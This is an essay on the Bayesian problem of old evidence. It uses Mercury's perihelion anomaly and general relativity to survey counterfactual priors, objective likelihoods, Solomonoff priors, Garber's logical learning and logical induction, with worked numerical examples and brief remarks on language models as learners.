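Glymour himself constructed a procedure that uses a counterfactual prior. It starts from a person's actual credences and lowers the credence in the evidence, E, to what it would have been in some earlier period. The other credences are adjusted to match by a rule of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, which leaves credences conditional on E, and conditional on its falsehood, unchanged. The person then conditionalizes on E. Suppose the physicist's credence in the anomaly is 0.99 and her credence in relativity, given the anomaly, is 0.1. If she lowers her credence in the anomaly to 0.2, her credence in relativity falls to 0.02.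 When she conditionalizes on the anomaly, it returns to 0.1. The anomaly has made relativity five times as probable as it would otherwise have been, although her final credence is practically the same as her original one. A counterfactual prior can therefore measure how much of her present confidence depends on the Mercury anomaly, but it cannot by itself explain why physicists became more confident in November 1915.

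Philosophers have generalised the idea using an ur-prior, a set of credences that comes before all evidence. A person's credences at any time should equal her ur-prior conditional on all her evidence, and she can measure the support from any one fact by leaving it out of that evidence, as Skyrms suggested. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes how philosophers have used such rules to handle lost evidence, corrected errors and newly learned theories, as well as confirmation. But he finds that they have interpreted ur-priors in different ways, which solve different problems. If an ur-prior is a person's state of mind at birth, it will contain no opinion about general relativity. If it represents her standards for weighing evidence, it may contain one, but nobody need ever have held those credences.

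### Objections to counterfactual priors

Glymour considered the counterfactual reply in 1980 and doubted that anyone could fill in the details. If a coin lands heads twice in three tosses, the relevant probability of that result is simply the one it had just before the tosses. There is no comparable moment for Mercury's anomaly. Le Verrier and Newcomb had both approximated an infinite series by its first few terms without proving that the series converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle obtained almost the same value by a method that did not need the assumption, but only in 1912. An astronomer's belief in the anomaly could have grown slowly over fifty years, or risen, fallen and risen again, and the amount of confirmation depends on which stage one picks. If relativity implies the anomaly, the anomaly doubles the credence in relativity when the earlier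 credence in the anomaly was 0.5, but raises it by only a ninth when that credence was 0.9.

Choosing a number for P(E) and leaving the other credences alone causes a worse problem. Suppose a physicist gives 0.6 to the existing theories, 0.1 to the new one and 0.3 to the possibility that all of them are wrong. The existing theories give E a probability of 0.1 and the new one makes it certain. If she calculates P(E) from the existing theories alone, as some Bayesians had implicitly done, she gets 0.06. The new theory's probability given E is then 0.1 / 0.06, or 1.67, which is impossible. If she includes the new theory, P(E) rises to 0.16 and the new theory's probability given E is 0.625, but the existing theories get the remaining 0.375. The possibility that all of them are wrong has dropped from 0.3 to zero without any evidence against it. To avoid this, she has to say how probable E would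 be if none of the theories she has thought of were true.

Glymour next asks how far back a physicist should go. He imagines that astronomers had measured the bending of starlight around 1900. A later physicist, judging how strongly this supported relativity, might imagine himself in the nineteenth century. But Johann Soldner had already used Newtonian reasoning in 1801 to predict that the Sun would bend light, by half the amount that Einstein finally calculated. A physicist who shared the prejudices of that century might have found some bending quite probable, and so been less impressed. The answer would be different for other periods. Glymour adds that if support depended on such reconstructions, a great many scientists would have judged their evidence badly simply because they hadn't studied enough history.

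Van Fraassen objects that the imagined history is much stranger than it looks. For astronomers in 1915 not to have known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the previous century of scientific practice would have had to be considerably different, and perhaps its politics and economics too. He sees no reason to be confident that scientists in that world would have taken Einstein seriously or understood what his theory implied for the planets. Van Fraassen suspects that if Einstein had instead published before anyone noticed the anomaly, he would have been a misunderstood genius.

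In some cases, nobody would have thought of the theory without the evidence, so there would be no theory to assess. Eells adds that knowing E may once have saved a person's life, so that if she had not known it, she would now have no credences at all. The case is a little contrived, but it shows that "what she would have believed" can't be quite the right quantity, since her death would have no bearing on how well E supports T.

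Removing a single fact from a body of knowledge is difficult even in a thought experiment. If a physicist deletes Mercury's 43 arcseconds but keeps the records of its passages across the Sun and the Newtonian calculation, she can derive the figure again. If she deletes the records too, she loses much of what she knew about Mercury's orbit, including observations that agreed with Newton. Howson and Urbach accepted that some evidence is too entangled with other beliefs to extract. Developers could literally carry out the removal by retraining a language model without the sentences that report the anomaly, but they would still have to decide what to do about texts that depend on it, such as Newcomb's tables.

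### Probabilities that do not depend on who knows what

Several of these objections lose their force if the probabilities don't describe a person's state of mind. Rosenkrantz treats the probability of E given a hypothesis as a timeless relation between two statements, similar to logical implication, so Newton's theory makes an excess of 43 arcseconds improbable whether or not anybody has measured it. P(E) is then the average of these probabilities across the rival hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and is normally below 1. According to Rosenkrantz, Glymour readily conceded at a conference that old evidence was no problem for Bayesians who take this "objectivist" view.

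Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a professor of psychological methods in Amsterdam, makes a similar point with dice in Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence*. Suppose an opponent with a reputation for cheating rolled four sixes in seven throws yesterday. Nobody doubts the result, but we can still calculate how probable it was under different hypotheses. The probability is about 0.016 with a fair die and 0.27 with a die loaded to land on six half the time, so the result favours that kind of loading by a factor of about 17. Already knowing the result doesn't change either number, because nobody has built the outcome into the hypotheses.

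Howson came to accept this position. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), he wrote that the subjective Bayesian theory, which he had defended for decades, could not solve the problem and was a failure as a foundation for a logic of confirmation. Mayo was surprised and wrote to ask whether he meant it, and she reports in Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* that he did. He reasoned that a subjective probability is supposed to be a person's actual degree of belief, so someone who is certain of the anomaly but assigns it a probability of 0.1 is reporting a belief she doesn't have. He now thought the counterfactual reply uses objective probabilities in a theory that doesn't allow them.

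Not all Bayesians accept that the subjective theory has a problem here, or even that Glymour's P(E) means anything. The astronomer William Jefferys, who had answered Glymour in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* (2007), commented on Mayo's post that we must state what every probability assumes. E has probability 1 if the assumptions include it and usually a lower probability if they don't, and he saw no mystery in using both numbers for different purposes. Mayo replied that this is hard to reconcile with the view that probability measures uncertainty, because nobody is uncertain about a result they have already seen. She could point to Jay Kadane, a well-known subjectivist statistician, who holds that an event has probability one or zero once somebody has observed it.

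Jefferys and Mayo seem to be talking about different quantities. A physicist can be certain that Mercury's orbit has the anomaly and still judge the anomaly improbable under Newton's theory. She needs her certainty about the anomaly to predict the next set of observations, and its probability under Newton's theory to judge how the old observations bear on that theory.

If we keep the evidence separate from the background, it no longer matters when astronomers became certain, whether Einstein would have been appreciated in another century, or whether the physicist would have survived without knowing E. But the evidence is still entangled with other facts we might include in the background. If the stated background includes the records of Mercury's passages, the anomaly is close to certain on every theory and so favours none of them. Somebody has to decide which facts belong in the background.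 Writing that choice down, as Jefferys advises, lets others criticise it but doesn't determine which facts to include.

The theory still lacks a prior, and Howson shows why it needs one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times and counts the heads. Now consider the hypothesis that the coin would give exactly that number and that the Moon is mostly green cheese. This hypothesis makes the result certain, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives any particular number of heads a fairly low probability. The Bayes factor therefore favours the hypothesis that includes the green cheese, and only a very low prior keeps its posterior probability low.

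For general relativity, Howson argues that the prior need only be more than negligible, because the Bayes factor is so large that the prior's exact value hardly matters. To support such a prior, he appeals to the theory's simplicity and to the opinion of leading physicists, including how quickly they accepted it after its early tests. The appeal to opinion is weak because the physicists knew about Mercury, so their good opinion may already reflect the evidence that Howson wants to add. He also gets such a large Bayes factor by comparing relativity with Newton's theory in its plain form, but by 1915 most defenders of Newton explained Mercury's orbit with hidden matter or an altered law of gravity.

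### Einstein against an adjustable Newton

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) compares Einstein's theory with a Newtonian theory that can be adjusted to fit the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Its data come from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, a Columbia University astronomer who rejected relativity and still believed in a ring of matter around the Sun. Poor gave the anomaly as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with a probable error of 1.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0. He reported Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

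If relativity is true, measurements should scatter around 42.9 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.0. I use the curve's heights instead of probabilities because the measurement can take any value in a continuous range. The height at Poor's figure of 41.6 is 0.16, compared with 0.20 at 42.9, so his figure fits relativity well.

The adjustable theory, with its hidden matter or altered law, has no single prediction. Jefferys and Berger stress that one has to decide what it leads one to expect before looking at Mercury. Newton's theory worked well elsewhere, so small departures were more believable than large ones. A departure as large as 100 arcseconds would have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. They therefore use a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. Adding the measurement error widens it slightly, to √(50² + 2²), or 50.04.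 Its height at 41.6 is 0.0056, and

Bayes factor = 0.16 / 0.0056 = 28.6 (before rounding the two heights).

The anomaly favours relativity by nearly 29 to 1, using the figures of one of relativity's opponents.

The measurement favors relativity even though the adjustable Newtonian theory can fit it better. With its free quantity set to exactly 41.6, the adjustable theory's curve reaches its full height of 0.20, against relativity's 0.16, a better fit by a factor of about 1.2. But the adjustable theory's probability was spread from below −100 to above 100, which makes the probability it gave the measurement about 35 times lower than its best fit would suggest. Dividing that 35 by the 1.2 gained from the better fit again puts relativity ahead by a factor of 28.6. Relativity had almost all its probability within a few arcseconds of 42.9, so a measurement of 10 or 80 would have been decisive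 evidence against it but would have barely affected the adjustable theory.

The standard deviation of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger let it vary. A narrower curve puts 41.6 far out in its tail, and a wider one is lower overall. The best choice for Newton, about 41.6, still leaves relativity ahead by 27.76 to 1. They then replace the bell curve with any distribution that is symmetric about zero and never rises away from zero, and relativity still leads by at least 15 to 1. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the others follow from the same measurement and error.

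| What the adjustable theory leads one to expect | Bayes factor for relativity |
|---|---|
| Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 50 | 28.6 |
| Bell curve around 0, best width for Newton | 27.8 |
| Any symmetric distribution that falls away from 0 | at least 15 |
| Any advance from 0 to 100, all equally likely | 16 |
| Any advance from 0 to about 47, all equally likely | 7.6 |
| Exactly 41.6 | 0.8 |

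The symmetry is important because matter inside Mercury's orbit would only push the perihelion forward, so a believer in Poor's ring had no reason to assign half his probability to negative values. Removing that half lowers relativity's guaranteed advantage from 15 to about 7.6. Jefferys and Berger say that symmetry makes sense at least for theories in which either sign is equally likely.

In the last row, somebody has adjusted the theory to fit Mercury and then presented the result as its prediction. The advantage disappears, and no one could detect the adjustment from the arithmetic. The calculation so needs its own counterfactual prior, a judgement of what a Newtonian should have expected if he had never heard of Mercury. This judgement is more manageable than van Fraassen's alternative century, because the motions of the other planets limit it and a critic can try other values to see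 whether the conclusion changes.

Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of an adjustable Newtonian theory would still favour it by 35 to 1. Jefferys and Berger call the evidence "moderately strong". That seems about right, and it is much weaker than the evidence appears in Howson's version.

Rosenkrantz gives another reason why Einstein's success is impressive even though the number was already known. Einstein wanted a reasonably simple theory that satisfied his general principle of relativity, not just any theory that gave 43, and he had no guarantee that such a theory would fit Mercury. When it did, the fit supported the hypothesis that a theory of that kind exists, as well as the particular equations.

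### A prior fixed before all data

Both the prior for relativity and the expectations of an adjustable Newton came from people who knew about Mercury and tried to think as if they didn't. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that one can avoid this by fixing every prior in advance with a mathematical rule. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, takes the rule from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s to consider every hypothesis that a computer could in principle calculate with. The prior of a hypothesis H is

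2^(−K(H)),

where K(H), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

This prior does not depend on what anybody knows or when they learned it. General relativity would have had the same prior in 1850 as in 1915, and it was already among the hypotheses, so nobody had to add it when Einstein thought of it. The rule also penalises theories built to fit the evidence, because a program with the evidence written into it must be at least about as long as the shortest description of that evidence. Suppose a Newtonian inserts an excess of 43 arcseconds by hand, and any whole number from 1 to 100 would have been equally easy to insert. Specifying 43 takes between six and seven extra bits, which lowers the prior by a factor of about 100. In Jefferys and Berger's calculation,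 the adjustable theory received a similar penalty, a factor of 35, through its Bayes factor.

However, nobody can calculate K. No program can find the shortest program for every hypothesis, because it would have to determine which candidates finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. Hutter accepts this and calls the universal prior a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate, for example with ordinary file-compression software.

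The rule is also less definite than it looks, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing languages alters K by up to some constant. This constant hardly matters for a long body of data, but it could easily exceed the six or seven bits at issue in Mercury's anomaly. Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, and recommends supplying all of existing scientific knowledge as well. He gives two ways to do this. The first is to measure the length of a hypothesis given that knowledge. But if the knowledge includes Mercury's anomaly, a theory can copy the number from it while adding almost nothing to its length, which removes the penalty for fitting. The second, which keeps the penalty, is to treat the knowledge as earlier data for the universal prior to predict.

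Hutter was more cautious later, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). He wrote that someone still had to present the arguments and proofs that Solomonoff's theory overcomes certain problems, including old evidence, and acknowledged that the attempt might reveal "some catch".

*Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes why any such rule is hard to apply to people. If a forecasting website gave points for old events, newcomers could claim that they would have predicted all of them, and would overtake members who had taken real risks. One can penalise a hypothesis for containing the answers by counting its bits, but nobody can measure a forecaster's length in bits. According to the post, simplicity may not fully solve the problem even where it can be measured, because reasoners are also uncertain about logic and mathematics. Solomonoff's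 method does not allow for that uncertainty, since its definition already includes the output of every program. Einstein, for example, had known the figure for Mercury's anomalous precession for years, and by November 1915 he had the right equations or very nearly, but he did not know that they gave 43 arcseconds per century until he did the calculation.

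## Learning that a new theory explains an old fact

In November 1915 Einstein discovered mathematically that his new theory, H, entailed an old fact, E. Howson mentions that the discovery gave Einstein heart palpitations. Let X be the statement that H entails E. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) proposed that it was learning X that raised Einstein's confidence in H. Einstein was already certain of E, but he had good reason to be unsure of X, because his 1913 draft theory had given 18 arcseconds instead of 43.

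The proposal also explains why an old fact sometimes doesn't raise credence in a theory. Asaph Hall chose the exponent in his law of gravity so that Mercury's orbit would turn by 43 arcseconds a century. He learned nothing when the law gave that figure, because X had been certain from the start. Garber says that in such a case the old fact has already affected the theorist's initial credence in the theory.

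Garber was explaining a change of belief in 1915. He didn't try to explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for a student who learned both the theory and the fact long ago, and left that question to some version of the counterfactual reply.

### Being unsure of a logical truth

If X is true, it is a logical truth, and the usual Bayesian theory does not allow uncertainty about logical truths. A person's credences are coherent if they would never lead her to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If H entails E, it does so in every possible situation, so anyone who bets against X is sure to lose. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every logical truth, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. She would know all the consequences of general relativity as soon as she heard its equations, without having to calculate them.

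Garber thought this absurd. On the usual theory, someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is merely uninformed, while someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million (1,000,003) is irrational.

The statistician I. J. Good had suggested that someone who learns that H entails E should raise P(E | H) to 1. But when E is already certain, P(E | H) is already 1, so this changes nothing. Garber concluded that X needs its own credence.

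To give it one, he changed what "whatever happens" covers. He suggested thinking of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator for particular problems, where others had imagined the mind of an ideal scientific robot. The user enters only the sentences that matter for the problem, and the calculator treats each one as a unit with no internal structure. If she enters H, E and X, the possible situations are the eight ways of marking them true or false. X is false in half of them, so a bet against X no longer loses in every situation and a credence of 0.3 in X is coherent. Garber builds in one piece of knowledge about what X means, which is that anyone certain of both H and X must be certain of E:

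P(H and E and X) = P(H and X).

He proved that a reasoner can obey this rule and still be uncertain about nearly every statement of the form "this entails that".

Suppose a physicist is certain of Mercury's anomaly and has the following credences.

| | X: the theory entails the anomaly | Not X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Theory false | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

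She does the calculation and finds that X is true. Only the X column is left, so her new credence in the theory is 0.12 / 0.30, or 0.40. That is double her earlier credence, although she was certain of the anomaly throughout. If she had found that X was false, her credence would have dropped to 0.08 / 0.70, or about 0.11.

The result depends on the top left cell. If she had regarded X and the theory as independent, that cell would have been 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.06, and learning X would have left the theory at 0.20. With 0.03 there and the totals unchanged, learning X would have lowered it to 0.10. Garber proved that for any intermediate credences in the theory and in X, there are infinitely many ways to fill in the table so that learning X raises the theory's probability. His proof starts from the independent value and adds a small amount. Subtracting a small amount instead would give infinitely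 many tables in which learning X lowers the theory's probability. Garber showed that an old fact can raise a theory's probability in this way, but he did not show when it should.

### Conditions under which the discovery helps

Richard Jeffrey tried to supply the missing condition in the same volume. He added a second statement, Y, that the theory entails that E is false, and required that

P(H | X or Y) ≥ P(H).

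He assumes that learning that the theory makes some definite prediction about Mercury, right or wrong, does not make the theory less credible. His other assumptions are mild. The physicist is certain of E and unsure of H, X and Y. She knows that X and Y cannot both be true, and that if H and Y are true then E is false. Since she is certain of E, the theory, H, must be false if Y is true. All of H's probability within "X or Y" therefore comes from X, so ruling out Y and leaving X raises the probability of H by a factor of at least 1 + P(Y) / P(X).

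If the physicist in the table gives Y a credence of 0.30, the same as X, then P(H | X or Y) is 0.12 / 0.60, or 0.20, and she just satisfies Jeffrey's condition. Learning X should then at least double her credence in the theory according to his formula, and it does.

The philosopher John Earman objected to this doubling. Whenever X and Y are equally probable, a theory that starts above 0.5 cannot satisfy the condition, because its probability would have to exceed 1. It is hard to see why old evidence should help only theories considered improbable. Sprenger adds that Jeffrey gave a poor reason for the condition. Jeffrey had pointed out that Newton was encouraged to find that his theory had implications for the tides before he knew what they were. Sprenger considers this a good reason to work on a theory but no reason to believe it. A theory with more implications can be wrong in more ways,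 and Popper had concluded that such theories are less probable.

Earman considered two replacements. One requires the theory to be more probable given X than given that it makes no definite prediction, which Sprenger thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other requires the physicist to be certain from the start that the theory implies either E or not-E. Scientists are seldom that certain. Einstein wasn't certain even after his calculation, and he admitted he had not proved that his solution of the equations was the only one for the case.

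In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with explanation and brought in the competition. In their version, X says that the theory adequately explains E, and Y says that its best competitor does. They assume:

- P(H | X, not Y) > P(H | not X, not Y)
- P(H | X, not Y) > P(H | not X, Y)
- P(H | X, Y) > P(H | not X, Y)
- P(H | X, Y) ≥ P(H | not X, not Y)

Together, these conditions imply that the theory is at least as credible in any case where it explains the fact as in any case where it doesn't. Learning X leaves only the more favourable cases, so it raises the theory's probability. The argument doesn't require exact numbers. The philosopher Molly Kao has defended the conditions with examples from the history of quantum theory.

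In *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019), Hartmann himself, writing with Eva, points out that the four conditions allow a theory to lose credence when a scientist learns that it explains the fact and its competitor does not. For example, the following credences satisfy all four conditions.

| Theory explains the fact | Competitor explains it | Probability of this case | Credence in the theory in this case |
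|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The theory's overall probability is 0.41. Learning that it alone explains the fact lowers this to 0.3, which makes no sense.

Eva and Hartmann remedy this by changing the last condition to an equality, so that the theory is equally credible whether both theories explain the fact or neither does. The first row must then have the highest credence. The equality seems too strong. If both theories fail to explain Mercury, a physicist has some reason to suspect that a third theory is true, and both should lose credence. To remove the absurd result, it would be enough to require that the theory be at least as credible when it alone explains the fact as when both do.

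They prefer a simpler model anyway, with a single statement A, that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. It has one condition, P(H | A) > P(H | not A). The scientist need not become certain of A. She raises her credence in it and recalculates her credence in the theory by Jeffrey's rule:

new P(H) = P(H | A) × new P(A) + P(H | not A) × new P(not A).

If the theory has a probability of 0.7 when A is true and 0.1 when A is false, then raising the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the probability of the theory from 0.16 to 0.58.

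The single condition is mathematically equivalent to the claim that A would raise the probability of H, so it assumes the conclusion at least as directly as Earman's first replacement. It is more plausible, though, because A includes the failure of the rivals. But a lot depends on the word "adequately". Eva and Hartmann say that Vulcan and Seeliger's dust were not serious competitors by 1915. Charles Lane Poor, who still believed in a ring of matter in 1921, would have disagreed, so Einstein's derivation would have raised his credence in A much less. A learner trained on a period's accommodations will be in Poor's position to the extent that it assigns them credence.

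Sprenger's own solution combines X with a counterfactual prior, here written p, which represents the credences of a competent scientist who does not know the observational record. He assumes:

- p(E | H, X) = 1
- p(E | not H, X) = p(E | not H, not X) > 0
- p(E | H, not X) < (odds on X if H is true) / (odds on X if H is false)

Under the second condition, what a false theory predicts is irrelevant to what will happen. If Steven has cancelled his ski trip, learning that he would have bought a new jacket for it gives us no information about whether he will buy one. The third condition is simplest when X is equally probable whether the theory is true or false. The right-hand side is then 1, and the condition requires only that E is not certain when the theory is true but does not entail E. Sprenger proves from these conditions that p(H | E, X) > p(H | E), and extends the proof to theories that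 make E very probable but not certain.

Suppose the theory and X are independent, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. E has a probability of 1 if the theory is true and entails E, and 0.1 otherwise. Learning only E raises a person's credence in the theory to 0.48. Learning only X leaves it at 0.2, and learning both raises it to 0.71.

Eva and Hartmann think the imaginary scientist is described too vaguely, since real experts with the same training disagree about such probabilities. They also see no reason why everyone should accept the third condition. This condition is demanding when X is less probable if the theory is true than if it is false, as Popper's argument suggests it would be. If the probability of X is 0.2 when the theory is true and 0.4 when it is false, E must have a probability below 0.375 when the theory is true but does not entail E. This requirement need not hold for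 every old fact, but it seems reasonable for Mercury, since it would have been a strange accident for the anomaly to be likely when a true theory of gravity did not explain it.

### Whether the derivation is the evidence

Howson argues that all of these solutions answer a different question. Physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity, and Einstein called it an important confirmation. Garber has to say that they were mistaken and that a theorem confirmed the theory instead. Howson accepts that finding the derivation was almost certainly the immediate cause of their new confidence, but a cause of belief need not be evidence, since a drug might also cause somebody to believe in relativity. He also thinks it bizarre that X, which is true for purely arithmetical reasons, could confirm a theory about the physical world.

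This is a strong objection to Garber's wording. But in Sprenger's numerical example, the derivation gives the theory no support without the fact. Before doing the calculation, the physicist gives the anomaly a probability of 0.37 if relativity is true, averaging over the possibilities that the theory does and does not entail it. Its probability if relativity is false is 0.1, so the anomaly favours relativity by a factor of 3.7. After the calculation, the factor is 10. She has learned from the derivation how strongly Mercury's motion supports the theory. On this reading, Howson is right that the evidence was Mercury's motion, and Garber is right that physicists learned in 1915 that relativity entails it.

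Howson also denies that logical omniscience is a problem. He notes that no computer can decide every question of logic, but nobody weakens the rules of deduction for that reason. The rules are standards, and people can learn to recognize a good proof. This is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what to believe before finding the proof. Howson acknowledges that Bayesians urgently need an account of uncertainty in mathematics. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers. Mathematicians discussed its probability because very many instances agreed with it.

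Howson has a more technical complaint, which he takes from Eells. Garber's physicist must be certain of simple tautologies she can express in her language, but she may doubt X even when X states an entailment of exactly the same form. Howson calls this "selective blindness". Garber had anticipated the point and suggested adding a rule that she must also recognize those simple entailments. The rule would change little in his account, since deriving planetary orbits takes more than elementary logic of that kind.

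van Fraassen asks what makes X mean "H entails E" in the first place. Garber's only rule is that H and X together guarantee E, and plenty of other statements obey it, including the statement "H and E". In fact, once E is certain, every statement obeys it. X could say that it rained in Berlin, and the table would look just the same.

Van Fraassen therefore adds a second rule. If a person would be certain of E on the assumption of H, whatever else she learned, she should be certain that H implies E. But someone already certain of E stays certain of it through every later update, so the rule requires her to be certain already that H implies E, and she can never discover it. She can avoid this only by considering what she would have believed without E, which brings back the difficulties of counterfactual priors.

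Garber answers that X gets its meaning from outside the calculator. The physicist knows that X is about a derivation because she would settle it with pencil and paper rather than by observation. That seems enough for a person, but a machine could not rely on a user to interpret its sentences, so something would have to connect its credence in X to the calculations it performs.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

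Most scientific theories make observations probable without entailing them, so Hartmann and Fitelson, and also Sprenger, wanted to include explanations of that kind. In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2017) accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but maintains that it can't be extended to these explanations.

In Kinney's main example, doctors treating a patient with lung cancer learn that smoking explains lung cancer, in the sense of making it sufficiently probable. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, those frequencies had already fixed their credence that the patient smokes, and the statement about explanation adds nothing. If they have just learned the frequencies, they have new evidence, and the problem of old evidence doesn't arise. Kinney calls this screening off, meaning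 that the explanation makes no further difference once one takes the frequencies into account.

Kinney then looks for a case without frequencies. Two materials are stored in the same warehouse for the first and only time, and the warehouse burns down. Chemists later develop a theory according to which the two materials probably ignite when close together. The fact that the theory explains the fire seems to count in its favour by itself. But Hartmann and Fitelson's first condition requires that the theory be more likely to explain the fire if it is true than if it is false, and Kinney sees nothing to justify this when there are no similar events to compare. If the theory rests on more basic chemical properties, there will be frequencies for those properties, and these will screen off the fact that the theory explains the fire.

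Kinney thinks Sprenger's version has a similar weakness. False theories often explain things well. For example, economists explain why electronics shops cluster on one London street using a model in which shops compete along a single straight line. If a theory's truth makes no difference to whether it explains E, Sprenger's third condition requires E to be more probable when a true theory explains it than when it doesn't. Kinney thinks the data screen off this difference too.

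Fitelson replied in correspondence that X could instead be the proposition that the theory fits the data. Suppose a straight line with a certain slope best fits some old measurements, and scientists independently develop a theory that implies exactly that slope. Discovering the match should raise their confidence in the theory, even though they have collected no new data. Kinney agrees, but says that the theory implies the slope deductively, so Garber's original version already covers the case.

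That concession gives the defenders most of what they need. If a theory makes an observation 90 percent probable, that follows mathematically from the theory, but someone may have to work hard to discover it. Similarly, doctors with ten thousand patient records don't know the frequencies those records contain until somebody counts. Kinney's screening-off argument applies to doctors who have finished counting, and it rules out extra credit for an explanation once every relevant probability is known.

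### Learners that have to calculate

Garber allows almost any credence in X before the proof. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives an example where one credence seems clearly better than others. The definition of π fixes its 10¹⁰⁰th digit, but a person who has to guess it will give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10. A theory of reasoning with limited computation should explain why that is sensible and how such credences should change as the reasoner computes more.

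In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims that haven't been proved. Ordinary probability theory says that if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 and later the AI researchers Abram Demski and Paul Christiano, had suggested relaxing this requirement until somebody proves the implication. But that leaves open what to believe about an implication that people suspect but haven't proved.

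Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true, so a credence of 0.5 is a price of 50 cents. A separate process keeps publishing proofs. The reasoner meets their standard if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast could earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. They gave an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to be useful.

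This relaxes the betting argument that led to logical omniscience. Coherence forbids every set of bets that is sure to lose, however much calculation it takes to find them. The new standard protects the reasoner only against traders with limited computing power, and only against losses that grow without limit. A price of 30 cents for X is therefore acceptable until a trader with an efficient method can show that such prices are systematically too low. The standard also provides the connection with calculation that was missing in van Fraassen's objection, because published proofs determine what shares in X are worth.

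In a market of this kind, shares in Mercury's anomaly already sell for a dollar, so nobody can profit by predicting it. But a trader who works out what the equations imply can still buy X at 30 cents. *Problem of Old Evidence* imagines a Dr. Bad, who writes the correct orbit for Mercury into a theory of gravity. Requiring predictions in advance would have exposed the trick, because Dr. Bad could not have known what orbit to write in. The market exposes it too, because the theory obviously entailed the orbit from the start, and shares in that statement never sold for less than a dollar.

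The standard does not determine how much the theory's price should rise. Once a proof of X appears, the prices of "theory true and not X" and "theory false and not X" have to fall towards zero, and the other two prices in the physicist's table have to rise until they add up to a dollar. Conditionalization would keep those two in the ratio of 12 to 18 and put the theory at 0.40. Logical induction doesn't require this, because it limits long-run losses but barely constrains how prices change on any single day. General relativity is also a theory about the world, so no published proof will ever settle what a share in it is worth.

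*Implications of Logical Induction*, a series of posts by Demski, uses logical induction to question basic principles of probability. Following Jeffrey, he rejects the principle that learning always means becoming certain of something. Someone who conditionalized on Einstein and Besso's first, mistaken result, that the draft theory gives 1,821 arcseconds, would have become certain of a falsehood, and further conditionalization could never have lowered that credence. If the physicist in the table instead raises her credence in X from 0.30 to 0.90 when she finishes her calculation, Jeffrey's rule raises her credence in the theory from 0.20 to 0.37. If she then finds a serious mistake and lowers her credence in X to 0.05, her credence in the theory falls to 0.13.

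One could object that none of this needs a theory, because the physicist's earlier credence was just a poor approximation to what an ideal reasoner would have believed, and the calculation corrected it. That answer was more satisfying when nobody could say what made one approximation better than another. In *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Demski looks for a replacement for the older Bayesian account of how people should improve their beliefs, and for people, the order in which they do calculations matters a great deal.

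A learner that already knows a theory and an old fact can therefore still become more confident in the theory by working out that it explains the fact. The learner must have been unsure of this connection beforehand. It must also think either that the connection is more likely to hold if the theory is true, or that the fact is improbable under the alternative theories. Its confidence will increase only a little if it believes a rival theory explains the fact equally well.

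In the famous cases, the first requirement is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model trained on today's text has read many times that general relativity accounts for Mercury's 43 arcseconds, so X is as old to it as E. Repeating the derivation would show that it can do the mathematics but should hardly change its credence in the theory. A model has more to learn when its training text contains both the theory and the fact but nobody has written down the connection. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* bases its solution on the idea that a person's beliefs come in separate fragments instead of a single consistent whole. A model could easily hold the theory and the fact in separate fragments, giving each correctly when asked but never using them together. It would then need only the calculation that connects them, without any new observations.

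## When the new theory was not among the learner's hypotheses

The physicist who discovered that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit already had some credence in the theory, 0.20 in the worked example. In 1900 nobody could have had any, because Einstein had not thought of it. If a learner's credence in a theory T is zero, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × 0 / P(E) = 0

for any evidence E. Conditionalization multiplies credences, and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. A learner that divides all its credence among the theories it knows has therefore ruled out every other theory for good, usually without meaning to. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, remark that such a learner never even gets as far as the problem of old evidence.

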